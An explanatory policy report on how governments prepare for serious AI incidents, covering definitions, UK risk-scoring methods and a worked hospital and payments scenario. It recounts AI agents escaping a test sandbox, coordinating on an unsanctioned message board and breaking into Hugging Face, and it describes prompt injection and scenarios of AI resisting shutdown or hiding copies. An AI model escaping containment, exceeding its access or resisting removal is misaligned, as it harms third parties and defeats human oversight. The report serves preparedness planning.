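# Government emergency preparedness for serious AI incidents

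## What counts as a serious AI incident, and how emergency planning works

Emergency preparedness for AI incidents is the work a government does in advance to detect, contain and recover from serious harm involving an AI system. It draws on planning for pandemics, terrorism and cyberattacks, but has been a separate field for only a few years. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed US arrangements and noted that the federal government's National Preparedness Report included no AI risks. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes US technical standards, to add AI to existing incident-response practice, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

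A serious AI incident occurs when the failure, misuse or uninstructed action of an AI system causes or threatens harm large enough to need a national government's response. Most problems with AI, such as a chatbot inventing a legal citation, fall well short of that.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for AI developers. An agent is an AI model connected to software tools and left to pursue a task over many steps. OpenAI was running these agents in an isolated test environment, with certain safeguards off, to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents bypassed the controls and began reaching the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised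 parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test.

About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, to review only the period from 7 to 13 July, Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

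Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its own monitoring. Its staff removed the intruder, and on 16 July it published a notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which also mentions a report to law enforcement. By then the company knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was or which model it used. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected.

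On 19 July, OpenAI detected agents tampering with its internal infrastructure, which was not part of the break-in. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI went public the next day. In its statement, OpenAI (2026) credits its security team with discovering the anomalous activity internally. That is accurate, but the team discovered it six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

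OpenAI had earlier signs of the problem. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert, on 5 July, led OpenAI to take a compromised server offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

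None of the accounts cited here describes a government official directing any part of the containment, which the two companies handled between them. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, the two research groups and the affected firms, but no public body. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, had been briefed on the disclosure and was monitoring the situation, according to CNA's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers push kill switch*. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported the same day that the FBI had declined to comment. A senator spoke with OpenAI employees, and two members of the House of Representatives proposed a bill.

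### Three kinds of incident

For planning purposes it helps to sort serious incidents by who would be able to stop them.

In some serious AI incidents, people misuse an AI system. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), gives the examples of a criminal who uses a model to help create a biological weapon and a state that runs cyberattacks through several accounts with an AI provider. Because these incidents involve a human adversary, police and intelligence services have a role in the response, as does the company that can close the accounts.

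In other incidents, a system that services depend on fails. For example, a model used in a hospital or a payments network gives wrong answers or stops answering. Nobody intends harm, so there is no culprit to catch. The response depends mainly on the engineers who repair the system and the staff who must keep the service going by other means until it is fixed.

The remaining kind is loss of control, where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Authorities cannot arrest or deter software. Whoever runs the model may be able to switch it off if they know it is theirs and still control the machines it runs on. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the original developer cannot switch off copies that others are running.

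The kinds of incident are harder to tell apart during a response than on paper. On 16 July Hugging Face did not know whether its attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none. Either way, it looked like misuse by an unknown person. Four days later it turned out to be a failure of oversight at a company testing its own products, although nothing on Hugging Face's servers had changed.

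### The definitions in use, and where they conflict

The fullest definition of loss of control comes from RAND, the American policy research institute. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This is a high bar. An agent that deletes the wrong folder has escaped human oversight, but it doesn't meet the definition because the result isn't catastrophic.

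US agencies set a much lower threshold in October 2026. NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents, and defined an "SI control incident". (SI stands for super intelligence, the term that a recent executive order tells agencies to use for AI in official communications.) According to the National Law Review, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

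The agencies needed a new term because "cybersecurity incident" describes cases where a computer system or the information on it is the target. Raunak and Cihon quote a working definition from a CISA playbook: an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems and information connected with it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, and it need not attack a computer. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical machinery. AI can also be merely a tool, as when a fraudster uses it to write more convincing emails. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, labels this role "deceiver".

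One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's servers, it was an ordinary cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI. Each company had half of the evidence, which was not enough to classify the event.

The events at OpenAI in spring are a good test of the October terms. On 8 May an agent tried to get around its restrictions and reach the internet but failed, which looks like a near miss. By 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, agents had succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the software meant to contain them. That fits the definition of a control incident, although no outsider had yet been harmed. The May events would not count under a definition that requires harm. Raunak and Cihon's working definition of an "AI-induced incident", which NIST presented five months before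 the October text, requires that the system "caused harm". A monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also classified the Hugging Face break-in on the basis of harm. Its machine-written entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), cites direct harm to property and organisational assets. The control-based definition is better for a government that wants early warning, because it covers an escape before any damage occurs, though it also produces many more reports.

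It is debatable whether the July attack was a loss of control in RAND's sense. Oversight failed for days, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software supply chain, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what was happening. The attack is probably best described as a control incident that was also a near miss for something serious.

These distinctions matter once legal powers depend on them. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed the attack, would let the Department of Homeland Security intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario". CNA describes this as a model carrying out a risky action its developer did not intend. The phrase resembles RAND's, but the threshold is closer to NIST's. The bill's sponsors aim the power at models that put human life or the economy at risk, so in practice that risk condition would have to be the main limit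 on when the department could intervene. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The October text does not supply one either, because it sets a threshold for company incidents that is far below the level of a national incident.

### A hijacked agent and a hospital outage

Suppose an AI agent handles a hospital's correspondence. A stranger sends an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward patient records, and the agent forwards them. This attack is called prompt injection. The October definition excludes it, because an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The stranger directed this one, so it is a cybersecurity incident. Raunak and Cihon likewise put prompt injection first on their list of attacks on AI.

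TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot and says the guidance addresses the laboratories but leaves out the organisations their agents harm. He has services to sell to those organisations, but the complaint has some merit. The distinction is useful to developers, because an agent that departs from its instructions by itself needs different training or tighter containment, while one that an outsider has hijacked needs better defences against attack. It doesn't help a hospital whose records are being leaked, since staff must cut off the agent's access in either case. Establishing the cause may also take time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that ordinary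 network monitoring may not capture prompt injection, and that AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. A reporting scheme that accepted only control incidents would require victims to decide whether an agent had been hijacked before an investigation could establish it.

It is even harder to tell whether an AI system was instructed when several agents are involved. OpenAI found that messages from other agents had led some of its agents away from their assigned goal. The phrase "one or more" in the US definition suggests treating the group as a single source, so messages between its agents would not count as instructions. But if an outsider hijacked the first agent and the rest followed its lead, it is not obvious whether the incident as a whole would count as instructed.

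In a different hospital case, a faulty update takes a large AI provider's service down for two days, and hospitals that use it to allocate beds and prepare notes have to turn patients away. Of the cases so far, this one most clearly needs a national government, but most of the definitions exclude it. It is not a control incident, because no agent did anything it wasn't instructed to do. Under the playbook's wording, it is not a cybersecurity incident either, because nobody acted without lawful authority, even though a system became unavailable. Nor does it resemble loss of control. Only Raunak and Cihon's AI-induced category covers it, since they include malfunctions and operational failures in critical infrastructure.

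Responding to another incident can also cause an outage. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who cannot tell how far an AI incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. In July OpenAI could stop its research model with little effect on anyone outside the company, because it was an internal prototype. Stopping a model that half a country's hospitals were using would end the original incident but cause an outage in those hospitals.

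### The planning chain

Emergency planning is a series of steps, each providing something the next one needs. The hospital outage can serve as an example.

Officials begin with a risk assessment, in which they estimate how likely a widely used AI service is to fail and how bad the failure would be. From this they draw planning assumptions about the failure's size, speed, duration and effects, which everyone then treats as given. In an invented example, the largest provider's service is unavailable nationwide for three days, without warning, and half of all hospitals rely on it. Planners often build such assumptions around a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of the risk that they judge plausible enough to plan for. They aim for specific quantities because they can't work out how much to stockpile from a description like "serious disruption".

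Then someone with the authority to commit the government has to approve the assumptions and the duties and resources that follow from them, because the document isn't binding until then. Approval should also settle which ministry or agency is the lead department, responsible for the planning and for running the response. In the outage case, the health ministry, the technology ministry and the cybersecurity agency could each claim the job or argue that it belongs to one of the others. Funding also depends on approval, since a finance ministry will want to know what it is paying for, such as three days of extra staff and paper systems for a specified number of hospitals.

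The remaining steps concern the emergency itself. Detection is how the government learns that an emergency has begun, and it includes escalation, which means passing a warning up to officials who can act on it. Response covers the decisions and orders that follow, some of which may need emergency powers, meaning legal powers available only in a declared or defined emergency. Continuity planning keeps essential services running in the meantime, in this case by letting hospitals admit patients without the software. An exercise rehearses all of these steps before an emergency, and planners should use any failures it reveals to revise their assumptions.

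In practice the steps overlap. Departments run exercises on plans that nobody has approved, and sometimes they receive money before they have a plan. But a gap in an early step affects the later ones. If no minister accepted the figure of three days for an outage, nobody will have funded preparations for the third day, and an exercise based on a one-day outage will go smoothly but show very little about how departments would cope with a longer one.

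### One plan for every cause, or a plan for AI

An all-hazards plan is built around consequences, such as loss of power, whatever their cause, while a hazard-specific plan focuses on one cause, such as pandemic influenza or an AI incident.

One argument for the all-hazards approach is that it avoids paying for the same preparations twice. A hospital without electricity needs the same generators whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent cut the supply. In July 2024, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike disrupted hospitals, airlines and banks around the world. Neither AI nor an attacker was involved, but a plan for coping without computers would have worked equally well in an outage caused by AI. Another argument is that responders seldom know the cause when they have to start. Hugging Face closed the flaw, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials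 before it learned who had attacked it.

Specific plans also tend to rest on particular scenarios, which may turn out wrong. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues worked through three: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up AI research, the foreign theft of a powerful model, and the use of a public model to make biological weapons. In the first, they foresaw a model finding flaws in the software that contained it, but not hundreds of agents breaking into another company over a test. A government that planned closely around that scenario would have prepared for a different event.

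Several bodies, however, hold that general procedures do not fit AI. Japan AISI says that existing incident-response frameworks do not adequately cover decisions nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour nobody can control. NIST's report on the May workshop warns that traditional response cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants said that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. They also said that because an agent can work through many connected services, isolating one machine, a standard first move against an intruder, may not contain it. These claims are mostly predictions by people whose job is to look for gaps.

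The Hugging Face case offers firmer evidence, because the ordinary tools did fail. The company wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because their safety filters could not distinguish studying an attack from carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model vetted and ready beforehand. A generic plan for a computer outage would not include that advice, or the names of the people at an AI company who can order a model shut down. Those names matter because in July only OpenAI could stop the attack at its source. A government may also lack the legal power to make a company switch off a model, even if it can requisition generators in an emergency.

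So the sensible arrangement is a common plan for the consequences, with an AI annex that adds the experts, company contacts, analytical tools and legal authority the common plan lacks. Wasil and colleagues' recommendations would mostly fit in such an annex, including clear duties for each agency, regular drills and agreed triggers for activating the plan. The triggers are the difficult part, because an annex that required proof that an AI developer had lost control of its own agents would not have been activated until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended.

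## How planning assumptions turn an uncertain threat into scenarios

A plan for AI incidents, whether an annex or a separate document, depends on its planning assumptions. These are the conditions planners choose to prepare for, rather than forecasts. A planner who assumes a three-day outage may expect most outages to be shorter, but has decided to be ready for three days.

The most important assumptions are the scale, speed, duration, geography and warning time of the emergency, because each affects a different part of the preparations. British planners assume a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026). Hospitals can use that figure to estimate how many patients to expect, and employers can use it to estimate how many staff might be absent. For river flooding, planners assume an event that lasts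 two weeks in a large urban area and cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, and the length of the outage determines how much generator fuel to store. In a total failure of the electricity network, customers lose power instantly and without warning, so only generators already in place will help. Water, fuel distribution and communications then fail rapidly, which leaves little time to bring in help. Geography matters because a neighbouring region can lend staff only if it isn't dealing with the same emergency.

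These figures also affect when legal powers must be in place. If an emergency can reach its full extent in four hours, a government can't wait for parliament to pass a law, so it needs the powers beforehand.

Departments also need to use the same figures, or their plans will not fit together. The UK government (2025) says in its Resilience Action Plan that it shares National Resilience Planning Assumptions with local emergency responders for this kind of planning.

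### How the UK builds and scores a scenario

The UK publishes an unusually full account of its method. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it. The latest version, the *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July and contains 87 risks and eight linked scenarios.

The department that owns a risk begins by choosing a reasonable worst-case scenario. Internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires this scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and to rest on suitable information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. Officials leave out highly unlikely variations, so the scenario is milder than the worst imaginable case. Every department must follow the same rule so that officials don't compare the best case for some risks with the worst case for others. If another version of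 a risk would need a substantially different plan, the department adds a scenario for it, as with coastal, river and surface-water flooding, which each have their own.

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within a set period. For accidents and natural hazards, the period is five years, and officials use data, modelling and expert analysis. For malicious acts such as terrorism and cyberattacks, it is two years, because those threats can change much more quickly. Officials assess the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025).

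Impact has seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. Officials score each from 0 to 5 and combine the results. The register gives these bands for likelihood and for two of the impact measures:

| Score | Chance within the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
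| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The highest likelihood band starts at 25% because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. Panels of experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the scores, and each score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence. The 2026 edition includes a new scenario in which an attacker takes over a water company's control systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the scenario's likelihood as 5–25% and its impact as moderate, which means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. Recovery could take several months.

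The two time periods make the scores less comparable than they look on a chart. A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year, while 10% over five years is about 2%. Both risks would score 4, although the first is about two and a half times as likely in any given year.

An AI agent that acts without instructions fits this scheme awkwardly. There is no attacker, so the risk would seem to belong with accidents and get a five-year period. But the two-year period for malicious threats would probably suit it better, because the government uses that period for threats that change quickly, and the abilities of AI agents do too. The calculation for malicious risks doesn't quite work either, since officials could estimate the agent's abilities and how vulnerable its surroundings are but would have no attacker's intent to assess.

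All of this applies to acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response. The UK government classes AI and climate change as chronic risks, which are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Officials study chronic risks with methods for thinking about the future and about how systems interact, because they find that scoring probability and impact works less well for problems with no clear beginning or end. A local authority can use a flood's assumed length and area to work out how many emergency shelter beds it needs, but a chronic risk has no comparable event to plan from. Departments must now show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones, so AI can affect the score of a cyberattack without having a scenario of its own.

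### The scenarios that researchers have proposed for AI

Since 2024 several researchers have tried to supply such scenarios. Wasil and colleagues start with five premises: progress could accelerate once AI systems do AI research, the systems could develop dangerous capabilities, they could become agents with goals, methods of control could fall behind, and developers may be unable to determine what the systems' goals are. They argue that a government should prepare even if only some of these premises hold, because a threat to national security deserves attention when it is plausible, even if it isn't certain. The premises alone are not enough to determine what a ministry should buy, so a planner has to work that out from the three scenarios built on them.

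In the loss-of-control scenario, a company's new system speeds up its research tenfold, and a few days to a few months later the system far surpasses the best human scientists. Employees are the first to worry, but they don't know whom in government to tell. A planner using this scenario would assume that warning comes from inside a single company, perhaps from one person. The first 48 hours after detection are for halting development, securing the model's parameters and gathering AI and security experts. So the government would need a staffed reporting line, a way to enforce a halt and a list of experts it can summon at short notice.

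In the theft scenario, a company has paused work on a powerful model until its safeguards are ready, and a foreign state steals the model's parameters, probably with an insider's help. Intelligence agencies may see signs of the plan beforehand, but after the theft the government has few options because it can't recall the stolen copy and the danger now lies in another country. Wasil and colleagues conclude that most of the preparation for this case should go into prevention, which would mean spending on security at AI companies rather than on response teams.

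The biological scenario begins when a company publishes a model's parameters after tests suggest that its safeguards are strong enough. Within a few months, somebody finds a cheap way to bypass them, and the model helps people design pathogens and buy the materials without triggering existing checks. Planners should assume that the model is widely available and will remain so. The emergency would be a disease outbreak, for which the useful stocks are vaccines, tests and hospital beds. The scenario doesn't include a number of cases.

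The 48 hours is the most useful figure in the three scenarios for an official on duty. The others mostly describe how fast the technology is moving, and none gives the number of hospitals affected or the length of an outage. Wasil and colleagues call their scenarios illustrative, and they work well for finding gaps in who would tell whom, but they are much less useful for deciding how much to prepare.

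Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works for *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control. They wanted to grade each scenario by its severity (how many people it affects and how badly) and its persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), using economic cost to measure both. Only 12 scenarios had enough detail to estimate that cost.

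They distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A deviation causes limited harm and is easy to stop, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions. They set the upper limit for a deviation at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the highest of the economic thresholds for a national-level event that the US Department of Homeland Security adopted in 2011, adjusted for inflation. Bounded loss of control does great damage but can be contained, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example.

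For a deviation, a planner would assume that the operator deals with it and that the government needs at most a way to hear about it. Strict loss of control leaves no response to plan, so any effort has to go into prevention. Emergency planning therefore concerns the bounded cases. In one that Stix and colleagues discuss, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, while hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. From this, a planner would assume that staff cannot use their own controls, that several sectors fail together, and that switching off the affected machines causes some of the damage.

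The study's use for planning is limited because its chart can't show an incident that costs little but is hard to stop. Stix and colleagues had too little information to estimate the cost of persistence separately, so they used the same estimate for both measures. The events at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face look like such an incident. Agents were escaping their restrictions from May, yet the known damage by mid-July was far below $1.4 billion.

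The other limitation comes from the literature they reviewed. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion. That is more than £20 billion, which would put it in the top band for economic cost on the British scale. Four of the 12 end in extinction. No scenario costs between $1.4 billion and $30 billion, although a first national emergency involving AI could easily fall in that range, as a few days of disrupted payments and hospital care might.

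*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers only catastrophic cases and separates accidental loss of control from the adversarial kind, in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. An accidental case might involve many agents interacting too fast for human oversight, and it ends once someone breaks the connection between them. A planner can therefore assume that disconnecting them at one well-chosen point will work, and can prepare automatic cutoffs like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. An adversarial system might adapt to each measure or leave dormant copies on other machines. The planner should then assume a longer outage, because the first measure fails and nobody can safely reconnect anything until engineers have removed the threat. Responders may not know on the first day which kind they are dealing with, so a cautious plan would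 use the longer duration for both.

The UK government has also published five scenarios for AI in 2030, which range from a "slow burn" to a take-off. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, officials hope departments will use them as a shared baseline for long-term planning. Such scenarios describe the state of the technology in a future year, so an emergency planner still has to choose an event of a particular size that might happen within them.

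### A worked example: payments and hospitals

The example below is illustrative, and all its figures are invented. A company that processes card payments and a group of hospitals both use agents from the same AI provider. The agents route transactions for one and allocate beds and update records for the other. One morning they start changing access rights that nobody asked them to change, and staff begin to lose access to their own systems. Suppose that planners have adopted eight assumptions for this event:

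| Feature | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Geography | The hospitals are in one region; the payment failures are nationwide |
| Warning | Six hours pass between the first credible alert and the first loss of service |
| Speed | All 40 hospitals, with 12,000 occupied beds, lose their systems within an hour |
| Duration | Services return after three days |
| Hospital capacity | Working on paper, the hospitals can treat 6,000 of their usual 8,000 emergency patients a day |
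| Payments | Card payments worth £400 million a day fail, and people replace a quarter of that with cash |
| Means of stopping | The provider can halt every copy of the model, at some point within two hours of an order |
| Changeover | Hospitals need three hours to print records and move to paper, and must finish before the order goes out |

If working on paper takes one extra clerk for every 25 beds, the hospitals need 480 more clerks at any time, or 1,440 a day across three eight-hour shifts. Each clerk can work one shift on each of the three days, so 1,440 is also the total number to recruit and train. Since all the hospitals fail within an hour of each other, none can lend clerks to the rest, and the plan has to provide for the full number at once.

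The backup capacity needed follows from the hospital and payment figures. Each day 2,000 emergency patients need treatment elsewhere, or 6,000 over the three days. If a quarter of them have to stay in hospital beyond the third day, the neighbouring regions must find 1,500 beds. They can do so only because planners assume a regional outage. In a nationwide outage, their hospitals would have the same problem. The extra demand for cash is £100 million a day, or £300 million in all, which requires 50 additional deliveries a day by vans carrying £2 million each.

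The time available for a decision is the warning time minus the time needed for practical steps. The hospitals need three of the six hours to move to paper and the provider may need two to halt the model, which leaves officials one hour to decide. Within that hour, somebody has to pass on the alert, somebody else has to understand it, and a person with authority has to accept the disruption of switching off a service that is still working, so a government that takes two hours to gather its ministers would decide an hour too late. Halting the model in time would stop the agents from altering patient records, which could take far longer than three days to repair. It wouldn't prevent the outage, because the hospitals lose the agents' work either way and engineers must check every system before reconnecting it.

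If the warning is two hours instead of six and nothing else changes, even an immediate decision might not stop the agents until three hours after services begin to fail, because the changeover and the halt together take up to five hours. Printing the essential records at every shift change might reduce the changeover to half an hour. The provider would then have to complete its halt within an hour and a half, and officials would have no time to deliberate, so they would need to settle beforehand who may order the halt and on what evidence.

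The total number of clerks would stay at 1,440, but not all of them could come from a reserve. If reservists need four hours to reach a hospital, six hours of warning would get them there before the systems fail. With two hours of warning, they would arrive two hours after the systems fail, so the first 480 clerks would have to be staff on duty whom the hospitals had already trained to do the clerks' work. The number of beds and the amount of cash would not change.

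Those quantities can change if nobody is able to order a general halt. Suppose there are again six hours of warning, but the agents run on an open-weight model and some copies are on machines that the hospitals, the payment company and the original developer don't control. The hospitals and the payment company can then only cut themselves off from other networks, and they risk a repeat when they reconnect. If planners extend the outage to ten days for this reason, the number of clerks' shifts rises from 4,320 to 14,400. People can't work ten days without a break, so with a limit of seven shifts each the plan needs about 2,060 clerks. The number of patients to be treated elsewhere rises to 20,000 and the cash needed to £1 billion. Officials gain decision time because they no longer have to allow two hours for the halt, but the halt was their most useful option.

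The warning time is the hardest of these figures to justify. For planning purposes, warning starts when someone believes an alert and passes it on, which may be much later than the alert itself. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI's staff let testing continue.

### Planning without base rates

One objection to building AI scenarios is that AI has no base rates, meaning records of how often similar events have happened. The British method expects a scenario to rest on data, intelligence or precedent. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, experts rate the likelihood of each hazard from historical data and then refine the rating in discussion. British officials could base their scenario of a cyberattack on health care partly on the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals, according to ITPro's *Threat of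 cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*. No AI incident of the size in the worked example has happened, and Stix and colleagues decline to say how likely their scenarios are.

Suppose AI agents capable of causing a national emergency have been in use for two years without causing one. A common statistical rule for events that have not yet occurred divides three by the length of the record to get a rough upper limit on their frequency, at 95% confidence. Here that limit is 1.5 emergencies a year, which would make at least one almost certain over five years. The lower limit is zero, so two quiet years are compatible with every likelihood score on the British scale, from 1 to 5. More years of data would help only to the extent that later AI systems resembled the earlier ones, which is doubtful.

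The usual reply is that planners can assume the consequences without estimating the probability. In the worked example, the hospitals need 480 extra clerks at a time whether the event has a 1% or a 20% chance of happening. All-hazards plans already use this reasoning, and the UK government relies on them because it can't predict exactly how risks will unfold. Canada similarly identifies the capabilities it needs to prevent a hazard or reduce its effects.

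This reply works for the basic preparations, which should go ahead despite the objection. One weakness is that a planner can't choose a worst case without some idea of likelihood. A "reasonable" worst case excludes highly unlikely events, so somebody has to judge which events those are. For floods, planners can use past records and models to set a rough limit. The AI scenarios that Stix and colleagues costed range from $30 billion to the end of humanity, and a planner can't tell from the consequences alone which one to prepare for.

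The consequences also depend on the cause more than the reply allows. A storm that cuts off a hospital's electricity doesn't deliberately target its backup generator, but an adversarial AI system of the kind Gruetzemacher describes might interfere with the backup too, particularly if it uses the same network. In the worked example, replacing a model that its provider could halt with an open-weight one more than tripled the length of the outage, even though the hospitals lost the same services on the first day.

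A department that relies on general plans for AI incidents should first check that those plans exist and have been tested. The UK has long listed severe space weather, when solar activity disrupts power grids and satellites, as a rare hazard. The National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) found that central government did not fully understand how different sectors would respond, including whether they would use general plans or specific ones. Sectors had done little to test those plans in exercises.

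The reply is weakest when it comes to money. Suppose that training and retaining the clerks costs £10 million over five years and would avoid £500 million of harm if the emergency came. On expected cost alone, this is worth doing if the chance of the emergency is above 2%, but a planner who can't choose between a score of 1 and a score of 5 can't tell whether it is. Printing patient records at each shift change and keeping a list of contacts at AI companies might cost £100,000 and avoid £50 million of harm. That would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.2%, which covers every band except the lowest. Cheap measures can therefore go ahead while the probability is still in dispute, but training the clerks requires someone in authority to commit to a view of the likelihood.

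## Who must approve the assumptions, and why approval stalls

In Britain, ministers rather than analysts decide whether to train 1,440 clerks for an outage that may never happen. Ministers control the money and can give orders to hospitals.

### What approval changes

Approving the assumptions settles which ministry is the lead department. The UK normally chooses the ministry with day-to-day responsibility for the issue or sector, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). (The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and coordinates the other ministries.) This rule identifies one ministry for a flood, but in the hospital example it identifies both the health and technology ministries. Until somebody chooses between them, each can reasonably wait for the other.

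Approval also obliges other departments to do their part. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July 2026 that each department holds its own legal powers and oversees its own public bodies (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026, a transcript not yet corrected by witnesses or members). A technology ministry can therefore write that hospitals must train clerks, but it needs the health ministry to make them do it.

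Agreement among officials isn't enough. Baroness Neville-Jones, a former security minister, told the same hearing that departments would often agree on a policy in the Cabinet Office, but the lead department's minister would then do something quite different, usually to the other departments' disadvantage. This led her to devise the National Security Council, where the prime minister and all the ministers concerned discuss a subject before the lead department decides what to do.

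The minister accountable for each department also controls its money, so a plan written at the centre of government has no budget until a department asks for one. McGuinness said he had three powers in his old job. He could call a meeting that people had to attend, speak to the Treasury about a department's money, and get the prime minister to reprimand its minister. The last two are hard to use against a department that has never agreed to do anything.

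Approval also settles which forecast departments use. In the hospital example, AI specialists might expect a ten-day outage because copies of the model survive on other machines, while the health ministry expects one day, as in its past computer failures. If organisations plan on different figures, the hospitals will have enough clerks for one day and the banks enough cash for ten. A single figure avoids this, even if it later proves somewhat wrong, but someone outside the lead department needs to check it. Ed de Minckwitz, a former chief of staff to the deputy prime minister, told the committee that departments should not mark their own homework and that the Cabinet Office should regularly test their assumptions.

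None of this guarantees that the work gets done. De Minckwitz complained that the government had set a target for its own organisations to be resilient to cyberattacks by 2030 and then postponed it. But he could only make that complaint because there was an approved date to compare with the new one.

### What officials can do without approval

While they wait for approval, officials can commission research, draft scenarios, compile lists of contacts at AI companies, invite hospitals to an informal exercise and run trials within their existing budgets. Two British pilot projects have used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

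They can't make another department's hospitals recruit staff, promise an AI company that the government will cover its losses if it halts a model, or authorize a duty officer to order the halt. In the worked example there was one hour to decide, and an official with an unapproved draft would have spent it trying to reach a minister. Only ministers could solve this problem, though an exercise might reveal it.

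### What Britain has approved for AI

The UK has an unusually clear public record of who must approve the assumptions and why approval stalls. It begins with the 2025 National Risk Register, which the UK government calls its principal risk assessment. The register mentions AI as a chronic risk but gives no scenario for it, so that label provided neither approved assumptions nor an approved plan.

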